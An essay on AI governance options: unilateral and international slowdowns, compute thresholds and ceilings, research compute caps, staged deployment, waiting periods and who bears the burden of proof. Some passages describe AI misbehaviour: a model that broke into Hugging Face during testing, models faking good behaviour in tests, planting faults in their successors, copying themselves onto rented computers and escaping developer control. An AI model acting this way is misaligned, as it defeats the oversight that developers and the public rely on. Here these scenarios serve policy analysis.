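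The AI Futures Project estimates from its model that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but still thinks the delay would matter less than Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research, if the company kept to that wait throughout the period of rapid progress.

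One company will delay one training run by six weeks, but in the model the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities is two to three days, after accounting for the research that continues in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers can still run experiments and find better training methods, so they may get more out of the run when it begins.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", given how close the leading US companies are to one another. If Anthropic led by three months, six weeks would be half of its lead. But that fraction probably overstates what the company gave up, because the research that makes the delay less effective also reduces how far the delay sets Anthropic back.

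Neither figure measures what Anthropic achieves during the delay. If six weeks of work makes the weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the original date. Outsiders can't easily check how Anthropic uses the time. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

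A delay by one company can also influence others. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in those practices. Such influence is plausible for inexpensive practices, but less so for a delay that could cause a company to lose customers.

A visible delay may also change what rivals expect. In Tan's example, a player should wait if the chance that its rival will deploy is below 65%, so evidence that lowered its estimate from 70% to 60% should lead it to wait. A six-week delay is weak evidence of restraint, but it is stronger than a statement that requires no sacrifice.

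Advocates of collective action doubt that such examples are enough. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter now signed by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

### One country slowing down alone

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. This implies that Chinese developers would advance at one-third to two-thirds of the recent American pace. The group expects them to slow down because much of their progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), and they would have less to copy once American models stopped improving.

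The follower's pace therefore matters as much as the size of the lead. If the leader pauses with a six-month lead, a follower catches up in nine months at two-thirds of the leader's former pace and in 18 months at one-third. Curbs on distillation would slow the follower, moving the catch-up time closer to 18 months.

Theft could remove the lead. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from being able to stop a determined government from stealing their models. If Chinese agents can copy a model as soon as a US company finishes it, moving faster only gives both countries dangerous capabilities sooner. A country that slows down while improving security might therefore end up with a larger lead.

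Chip controls affect how fast the follower can move on its own. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that China meaningfully lagged only in computing power, because it couldn't make enough advanced chips. Anthropic credits the lead in computing to American and allied innovation and to export controls. Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing Chinese competitors, but the argument is sound as long as the controls work and don't discourage China from making an agreement.

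Amodei opposes a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills on chip controls. Many precautions would hardly affect the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost of safety testing, including staff and delays, at about 1% of the cost of training.

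Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind.

An international agreement could allow a delay of years or even decades, but it is harder to reach and maintain. The AI Futures Project warns that unused computing power would accumulate during a long slowdown and could make progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Tan adds that monitoring could calm a race early on but cause a sprint at the end, when the trailing country sees that its rival is about to deploy. So far the two governments have taken smaller steps, including a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes.

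A country can wait alone and keep its lead only if its safeguards take less time to build than its rivals need to catch up. If China would need a year to catch up, the United States could stop for nine months to secure its companies' models and still be ahead when it resumed. But it could not stop for five years to solve alignment unless China stopped too.

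## How compute decisions would change

A government that wants to slow AI development, alone or with others, will probably start with computing power, because inspectors can count chips. Current laws use training compute only to decide which developers have to follow the rules.

### Compute thresholds in law

| Rule | Training compute | Further test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10<sup>25</sup> operations | None | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
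| California's SB 53 | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million, for most duties | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Revenue over $500 million, for the main duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's proposal | Over 10<sup>25</sup> | AI revenue over $500 million, or AI research spending over $1 billion | Proposed in June 2026 |

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, also lets the European Commission classify a model below that threshold the same way. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

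The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning as well as for the first training run. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year (definitions are in Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*). Legislators had raised that figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York first defined large developers by their compute but later switched to California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the final figures.

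The spending test in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover a well-funded laboratory that has no customers yet, while California's revenue test would exempt it from most duties.

None of these figures limits exposure. A developer covered by the California law can train a model a thousand times larger if it publishes the required plans and reports. The European Commission can restrict a particular model, and Anthropic has proposed giving the US government a similar power. In both cases, officials would have to judge that model's risk first.

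Regulators who revise compute thresholds also have to choose between covering only the largest models and covering every model with a given ability. The first aim requires a higher threshold every year, because training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The second requires a lower one, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would spare smaller companies some paperwork, but it could also exempt a dangerous model trained with little compute.

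Rules based on training compute miss what a model gains from running for longer, as Xavier pointed out. *Beyond Training* (2026) still considers them useful as a first screen, though not as the whole system. That is reasonable for rules that only decide who is covered. A ceiling on training compute would miss the same gains, and its failure would matter more.

### A ceiling on training compute

A ceiling would ban training any model with more than a stated amount of compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could enforce one through an international agreement. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let developers evade the ceiling. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants governments to keep this option open even if they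 never use it.

Barnett would limit training because it is much easier to monitor than the use of trained models. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner also can't prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted, because the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

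The ceiling protects people only while a dangerous model needs more compute than the ceiling allows. Suppose the model needs M times as much today, and the amount needed falls by a factor of g each year. The protection then lasts

years of protection = ln M / ln g.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | How long a tenfold margin lasts | How long a hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
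| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 14 months |

These rates cover the range that researchers consider plausible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Older estimates were lower. A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found two- to sixfold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the efficiency of running models, rather than training them, improved about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the rate at 16- to 60-fold.

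The MIRI estimate suits this purpose because it measures how quickly developers match an existing ability with less compute. But it combines subjective weights with lines drawn through the most efficient models at each level of ability. Epoch AI warns that such lines often rest on a handful of models and have sometimes implied absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year. Nobody can rule out the high figures either, because companies rarely publish their training compute and the estimates mostly leave out improvements in the later stages of training.

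As algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models under the same compute ceiling, but the ceiling might also slow those improvements. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in tiny experiments and 26 times less in experiments 30 times larger. If most improvements work this way, developers restricted to small training runs would gain less from them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. But the transformer experiments were at least 100,000 times smaller than a frontier training run, so they don't establish that a ceiling would slow progress.

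Distillation could also use up the margin in a single step. Epoch AI describes an early case in which a small model kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. But someone had to train the larger model first, so a ceiling works much better if governments impose it before anyone has built a dangerous model.

### How wrong the rate can be

An info-gap analyst would ask how fast the compute requirement could fall before the ceiling stopped protecting people. If the requirement is currently M times the ceiling and regulators revise the ceiling every T years, the ceiling protects people between revisions as long as the requirement falls by a factor of no more than M<sup>1/T</sup> per year.

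| Time between revisions | Highest rate with a tenfold margin | Highest rate with a hundredfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 2 years | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 1 year | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 6 months | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |

Suppose regulators assume a threefold annual fall and revise the ceiling every two years. A tenfold margin would fail if the true rate were just over 5% higher than they assumed. If they adopted Epoch AI's best guess and revised the ceiling every year, the margin would run out exactly when the next revision was due, leaving no room for error.

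If the fall is fiftyfold a year, regulators would need a margin of 2,500 if they revise every two years, 50 if they revise every year, and only about 7 if they revise every six months. Frequent revision is better because a wider margin forbids more models that are harmless. But the interval has to include the time regulators take to notice a change and agree on a response. The EU has kept the same figure since 2023, and over three years even a hundredfold margin is too small if the fall is more than a factor of 4.6 a year.

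This calculation treats only the rate as uncertain, but the margin is a forecast too. To set it, someone has to estimate how much compute a dangerous model would need today, including one that runs for a long time on each problem.

Each cut also makes the ceiling harder to enforce. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of enforcement methods, finds that as a ceiling falls, the part of enforcement most likely to fail is inspectors' ability to detect hidden chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, one chip would be enough after five years, and if it fell threefold a year, after about ten and a half. Barnett thinks compute limits would probably become infeasible by the time a single consumer chip was enough. Barnett would therefore restrict research as well, perhaps with regular interviews of leading researchers. Restricting research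 would be far more burdensome than counting chips, and hard to justify to people who doubt the danger.

### Building in stages

Real-options analysts would look at the decision to build data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will probably expand tenfold at a time, deciding after each step whether to continue, instead of paying for a thousandfold expansion at once.

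For example, suppose four data centres cost 36 if a company orders them together, or 10 each if it orders them one at a time. If p is the chance that it will want to stop after the first, ordering them one at a time has an expected cost of 40 − 30p, which is less than 36 when p is above about 13%.

The savings from staged construction go to the company, and managers would normally stop building because sales were weak, but a dangerous model may sell very well. Staged construction therefore protects the public only if the decision to continue also depends on safety, for instance on whether the safeguards for current models have held up in outside tests. Longer lead times make this harder because a company has to order the next data centre before it has learned much from the last one.

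A company can choose how to use a data centre after it is finished. Suppose one is worth 100 for research. If a regulator halts the research, the data centre is worth 80 with contracts and equipment that let it serve customers, and 20 without them. These add 60 to its value in a halt, so if they cost 6, the company should buy them when the chance of a halt is above 10%. The public also gains, because a halt would cost the company 20 instead of 80, and its managers would have less reason to fight one.

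### Capping the share used for research

A policy could set fixed limits on how companies divide their computing power. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring frontier companies to use at least 70% of it to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check that the customers were real. Companies would also have to agree not to train on customers' data or buy data generated by AI. Otherwise, they could pay an outside firm to do part of their research and count that firm as a customer.

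Auditors would mostly check that companies publish the research they count toward the safety share, because outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and a lot of work is both. If a company has to publish its code and results, its rivals can use any capability gains it funds, so it has little reason to pass off capability research as safety research. But it may also keep its best methods out of the published experiments, which would make the safety work less relevant to its real models. The group would therefore start with a share of about 5%, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the share if the research proved useful.

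These checks are easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and a dishonest official would find it harder to hide a false count of chips than a biased risk estimate. In August the group favoured a ceiling on estimated risk, but by December it preferred caps on research compute for now. Lifland thinks officials who decide which models to block can't avoid contested judgements, but he would still give them that power.

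The group modelled the 70% and 25% floors from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering. It assumed that capability research would effectively get 10% of the compute, counting its own 5% and the equivalent of another 5% from useful discoveries in safety work. As with any constant quota, most of the delay came while models were still relatively weak. The group would prefer the delay to come later, when models could help more with safety research. Regulators could tighten the floors as models improve, but they would then need the capability measurements that a fixed limit was meant to avoid.

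The starting point also depends on a judgement. Members of the group expect full automation of software engineering between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be worthwhile now, but all would begin with a moderate trial.

Another weakness of a cap on the share is that it allows more research as the company grows. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, and reports that it is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, or about $40 billion a year, the floors would require about $28 billion for customers and $10 billion for published safety research. The remaining $2 billion is more than four times what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. A company that had to cut capability research from half of its compute to 10% would be back to the old amount in about 14 months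 if its total compute grew fourfold a year.

A company could raise its research budget by buying more chips for customers. An absolute cap would prevent this, although it would weaken as research methods became more efficient. The cost to companies would depend on demand. When customers want more computing power than companies can supply, a company can sell what it no longer uses for research, but in a slump the 70% floor could leave chips idle.

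### Hardware build-up as exposure

Chips that now serve customers can be switched to research, so a limit on their use leaves a growing stock of hardware that could produce a sudden surge if the limit ended. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares this to building with flammable wood while holding back a fire.

The AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China would pause software progress from about 2030 but let hardware grow roughly a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The group estimates that ten times the compute would make runaway AI research about five times as fast. At that rate, a process that would have taken a year without the added hardware could take two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

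The same estimate applies to a shorter national limit. Suppose the limit delays the dangerous stage of automated research by two years while hardware grows fourfold a year. If the limit then ended, that stage would run about seven times as fast, so 12 months of progress would take less than two months. People would have gained two years to prepare but lost ten months of the period in which the group thinks time is most valuable. That could still be worthwhile if they used the two years well. The fivefold figure is rough because nobody has seen AI research run without human help.

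The AI Futures Project proposes deterring a surge by placing each country's data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts this would work, because detecting a violation could take days, which might be too long. A country that destroyed its rival's data centres would also expect to lose its own.

Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly, because this preserves option value. If software proves too dangerous, governments can allow more chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already allowed. The argument about reversibility is persuasive, but limiting hardware has drawbacks. With more compute, developers can use large models whose reasoning people can read, which are probably safer than smaller, more opaque ones. Secret projects can also steal software more easily than chips.

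A hardware limit would slow ordinary progress too. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculate that if compute grew more slowly, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow proportionally more slowly. However, their model rules out runaway progress from software alone, the danger that most worries supporters of these limits.

How a limit ends matters as much as how strict it is. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* lists several ways a ceiling could disappear suddenly. A law could expire without renewal, or a government could repeal it because attitudes had changed or a rival had made a breakthrough. Legislators could reduce the danger from expiry by writing a gradual exit into the law. The AI Futures Project estimates that raising the research share from 10% to 100% at once would make research about five times as fast, while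 doubling it to 20% would make research only about 1.6 times as fast, which would leave time to watch the results. A panicked repeal would remove the gradual exit too, and then only a smaller stock of chips would limit the surge.

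## How deployment and staging decisions would change

Limits on computing power can delay a dangerous model. After training a model, a developer still has to decide who may use it and for what. Staging means expanding these permissions in steps, with a decision before each new one.

### Six steps in order of reversibility

| Step | What the developer can withdraw | How fast | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
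| Internal testing | Every running copy | Minutes | Abilities and faults that its testers look for |
| Internal use for research | The model, but not the code, data and newer models it helped to make | Minutes for the model, perhaps months to check its work | How it behaves on long, real projects |
| Selected outside users | Access, but not answers already given | Minutes | How known experts use it, and faults that staff missed |
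| General access | Access, but not answers already given | Minutes, or longer if customers depend on it | How strangers misuse it |
| Permission to act in critical systems | Future actions only | As fast as people can take over the work | How it copes with rare emergencies |
| Published weights | Nothing | Never | What people can do with an unrestricted copy |

The times are approximate and cover only how fast a developer can stop a model. Stopping it doesn't undo what it has already done. Even testing carries some risk, since the model that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

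A hospital can immediately revoke a model's permission to schedule operations, but if it has dismissed the people who used to do the scheduling, it may need months to replace them. For the deployment to stay reversible, the hospital has to keep paying trained schedulers and regularly have them take over from the model.

Internal use for research may be harder to reverse than general access if the model helps to build its successor. Such a model can leave faults in the successor's code and training data, and a hostile model could do this deliberately. Internal use involves few people and the developer can stop it at any time, but the developer might then have to check months of work, or go back to an older model and train again.

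### Internal use while the public waits

In 2026, developers and governments often delayed public release while internal use continued. Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026). The US government also restricted the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and used export controls to delay Anthropic's Claude Fable. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

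The essay argues that such delays can raise the risk of an AI takeover. If a company uses a model with harmful aims to build a stronger one, the second model may inherit those aims. By the time anyone debates whether to release the second model, it may be able to fake good behaviour in tests or influence the debate, and competition will push the company towards release. It would be better to intervene before the first model starts doing research.

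Delaying the first model's public release doesn't help with that, and it has drawbacks. Outsiders get less experience of what the newest models can do, so they are less prepared for the next model. The company gains power relative to everyone else, and independent researchers can't use the model for safety work. According to the essay, giving access to selected users probably wouldn't avoid most of these problems. The essay therefore advises against delaying public release unless the developer also slows internal use and development.

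The essay also gives arguments against its own advice. Public release lets criminals use the model, so a delay probably reduces misuse for some weeks or months. The effect over the next few years is unclear, because a delay also keeps the model from defenders, who may later face a sudden jump in what attackers can do. Rival developers can also use a released model for their own research or train on its answers, which the essay describes as perhaps the biggest disadvantage of release.

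The argument is strong for dangers that begin inside the company but weaker for biological weapons, because one epidemic soon after release could outweigh everything the public learned. The essay suggests that refusals can block biological misuse while harming defenders less than they do in hacking. A developer with good filters could therefore release a model to the public before using it for research. Anthropic judged that its filters were not yet good enough for more capable models, so the argument implies that it should slow internal use too. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying that the company did limit internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

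### Waiting periods before a model does research

A waiting period directly restricts how companies use a new model internally. As an experiment, Anthropic will not use a new frontier model for research on improving future models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies, and an agency could lengthen it. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project suggested allowing companies to use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.

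A waiting period does not depend on a forecast of when AI research will speed up, because it has more effect when progress is fast. A nine-month lag keeps a company's research one and a half generations behind if the company trains a new frontier model every six months, and four and a half generations behind if it trains one every two months. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development can accept the rule because they expect it to have less effect.

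Companies would also probably want to sell a model during the nine-month lag, when they couldn't use it for research. The public would then see what the model could do before it helped build the next one, which would reverse the usual order.

Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimates are about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second, on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A law that covered only models with a new name would achieve much less.

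Häggström is almost speechless at how short a 14-day wait is. He calculates that the waits would add up to a delay of only 84 days, even if six more generations separate today's models from ones that nobody can stop and no progress happens during the waits. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

The length of the wait also affects how much people can learn before it ends. Under its policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on its Risk Reports within 30 days. The company also has 30 days to publish an analysis after finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Even if Anthropic found this on the day training ended, a 14-day wait would let the model spend 16 days on capabilities research before the analysis was due. The evaluators who now work inside the company might notice a problem sooner,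 but 14 days is too short for the company's own review timetable. A wait of 60 to 90 days would leave time for a review and a response.

A wait of any length is hard to enforce. Auditors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A company could also run forbidden work on unmonitored computers. For this reason, Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule about internal use requires audited reports of how companies use their computing power.

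A waiting period can cover internal use alone or external use as well. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge waiting periods to be about as good as caps on research compute, or slightly worse. They would use both if politics were no obstacle, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more benefit in the long term.

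### One release under three rules

The same staged release can look quite different under each method. Suppose selected outside users are trying a model that the developer thinks has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If the model is safe, general access today is worth 100, and each month of delay reduces that value by 3. If the model never goes beyond the selected users, it is worth 10. If the model is dangerous, the loss is 15 while only the selected users have it and 3,000 after general release. The developer expects each month of use to reveal half of the remaining dangers.

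A real-options analyst would stay at the current step as long as another month of learning prevented more expected loss than the delay caused. The first month of learning prevents an expected loss of 2,985 × 5% × ½, or about 75, while the delay causes an expected loss of 3 × 95%, or 2.85. The loss prevented halves every month and would be only 2.3 in the sixth, so the analyst would open general access after five months.

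This date isn't very sensitive to the size of the loss. The analyst would move after two months if a dangerous release would lose 300, and after nine months if it would lose 30,000. The date is much more sensitive to the assumption that each month reveals half of the remaining dangers. A real trial may reveal the easily found dangers first and then very few of the others.

Suppose the developer requires an expected value of 60. An info-gap analyst would ask how badly the trial could perform before the plan failed to meet that requirement.

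| Months with selected users | Value if each month reveals half of the remaining dangers | Lowest monthly share that still gives 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.0 | 44% |
| 5 | 75.3 | 33% |
| 7 | 73.1 | 28% |
| 9 | 68.3 | 27% |
| 11 | 62.8 | 30% |

Nine months is the most robust choice. It gives up 7 points under the best estimate, but still meets the requirement if each month reveals only 27% of the remaining dangers. Waiting longer leaves less room for error because delay lowers the plan's value. As usual with this method, the choice depends on the requirement. A developer that needed only 8 points would stay with the selected users permanently, because that plan is worth 8.75 however few dangers the trial reveals.

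Under a fixed loss ceiling of 20, the developer has to show that its safeguards would keep the largest possible loss within that ceiling before it opens general access, even if time has passed without trouble. The developer could also raise the limits on users and permissions separately, for example by letting everyone ask the model questions but allowing only selected users to have it run code.

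| What happens | Option value | Info-gap, with a requirement of 60 | Loss ceiling of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No danger appears, but the safeguards remain unproven | General access after 5 months | General access after 9 months | Stay with selected users |
| After 2 months, the developer shows that its safeguards cut the largest loss to 20 | General access at once | General access at once | General access at once |
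| After 3 months with no danger found, the trial stops revealing anything new | General access at once | General access at once | Stay with selected users |

The three methods agree when the developer has good evidence about its safeguards and disagree most when learning stops. A real-options analyst then has no reason to wait, and accepts the remaining 0.7% chance of danger because the expected gains are larger. Someone who follows the ceiling would object that the model could still cause a loss of 3,000.

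By the developer's estimates, keeping access limited to selected users gives up about 67 points compared with the five-month plan, which is a large loss if the estimates are right. But if the trial with selected users could never have revealed the danger, immediate general access would have an expected value of −55, and the real-options analyst would also keep access limited. The fixed limit is therefore most useful when nobody can show that the trial finds the dangers that matter.

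### When to expand and when to retreat

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals' models already pose. CyberScoop reports that Amodei has suggested Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause is necessary.

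A developer that waits for better safeguards needs a way to tell when they work. If experts make 300 independent attempts to get past a filter and all fail, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such attempts would succeed. To be equally confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would succeed, it needs about 3,000 failures in a row.

A low success rate in testing may not be enough, because if 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer therefore also has to limit attempts, for instance by closing the accounts of people who keep trying. It can measure how well these limits work without forecasting how many people want to cause harm, but the experts who test them have to be at least as skilled as real attackers.

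Pulling back a deployment also takes time, so the lead-time rule from flood planning applies to the size of each expansion. If the number of users doubles every week and the company needs two weeks to notice a problem and decide what to do, the number will have quadrupled by the time it acts. The company should therefore stop and check when it reaches a quarter of the number of users it is willing to expose.

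A single engineer on duty should be able to return a model to the previous deployment stage within minutes, because a mistaken rollback is usually easy to correct. Expanding deployment can wait for approval from several people, including someone whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

### The Scenario Response Registry

One company's trigger may also depend on what others do. If a model copies itself onto rented computers, its developer may know what to look for, but only the cloud company can switch those computers off. The Scenario Response Registry, Mengesha's scheme for filing emergency plans in advance, is meant to close such gaps.

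An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios. One could be a model that escapes from its developer but fails to improve itself, leaving people unsure how dangerous it is. Each participant, including operators of critical infrastructure, would file a dated plan in a standard form, stating what would make it act and what resources it had set aside. The registry would check the plans for gaps, such as a developer and a cloud company each expecting the other to act first. Regular drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. The scenarios might be made public, with the responses shared only among the parties involved.

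Companies with good plans would earn rewards, which might include lighter regulation, access to publicly funded computing power or the right to bid for government contracts. Regulators would keep scoring the plans and use the scores to decide how often to audit each company and how much capital it must hold.

If a company also posts a bond, the bond must be large enough that the company would expect to lose more by ignoring its own trigger than it would save. For example, if withdrawing a model would cost the company 40 and there is a 50% chance that anyone would discover it had ignored its trigger, the bond must exceed 80. But a company that writes its own trigger can protect its money by choosing one that will almost never be met. The scores would have to penalize this, so the reviewers would need some idea of what a sensible trigger is.

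Mengesha also recognizes that companies may file plans they can't or don't intend to carry out, and that officials may mistake a full registry for real preparation. Companies could also press the panel to leave out awkward scenarios. Still, a first version would need only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, and it could start in one country. It would be useful even without agreement on how likely each scenario was.

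### Who has to prove the case

Staging rules matter most when the evidence is unclear, because someone still has to decide whether to keep the model at its current stage or move it to the next. Anthropic's policy recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety once their models pass certain thresholds, and that outside bodies should probably judge those arguments. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations unconditionally, but if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model, it commits to delaying its own models until it has such an argument.

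Under Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that a risk was foreseeable and imminent before it could block a model's release or use (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The danger would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

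Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. The safety advocate Nathan Calvin points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

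The required damage is fairly low, far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the word "imminent" is a larger obstacle. A model that could help someone make a pathogen may be dangerous for months before anyone tries, and a model that does AI research may cause harm only through its successors. The government would have to prove a forecast in court, with evidence that even evaluators inside the companies have found hard to interpret.

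Suppose 95 of 100 models are safe and 5 are dangerous. Developers can make a strong argument that 60 of the safe models are safe, and the government can prove that one of the dangerous models poses an imminent catastrophe.

| Who has to prove the case | Safe models held back | Dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 35 | 0 |
| The government | 0 | 4 |

If holding back a safe model causes a loss of 30, requiring developers to prove their models safe causes a total loss of 1,050. Requiring the government to prove models dangerous causes a total loss of 1,200 if each dangerous release causes a loss of 300, so the two rules are about equally good. If each causes a loss of 3,000, the total under the government rule is 12,000, and developers should have to prove safety. This assumes that no developer convincingly argues that a dangerous model is safe. If one did, the developer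 rule would still be better at a loss of 3,000 per dangerous release, but worse at 300.

Anthropic has reasons to want a court involved. The government had already used export controls to delay one of the company's models, and an agency that can block models on weak evidence could use that power against a company it dislikes. A spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim is very critical of the draft but prefers its provisions on company security and automated AI research to those of the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill already in Congress.

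A court can review an agency's decision without starting from the assumption that the model should stay in use. The October draft is also weaker than Anthropic's June proposal, which would have let the government block or deter models that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The Decoder reports that the June framework would have rated evaluators and assigned them to companies, so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient one. Under the October draft, evaluators could certify themselves and take payment from the companies they assessed, as long as the amount didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the model could stay in use while the department prepared its case and the court considered it.

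After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. Amodei went further in November. In a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei said the government should be able to use a defined administrative process to block releases, training and internal use that pose an "unacceptable risk to the public".

Legislators could assign the burden of proof according to how hard a step is to reverse. They could require the government to justify blocking a small trial that the developer can end in minutes, and require the developer to justify giving a model control of a power grid or publishing its weights. Internal use for research would be the hardest step to classify, because the developer can stop it at once but may not be able to undo its effects on the next model.
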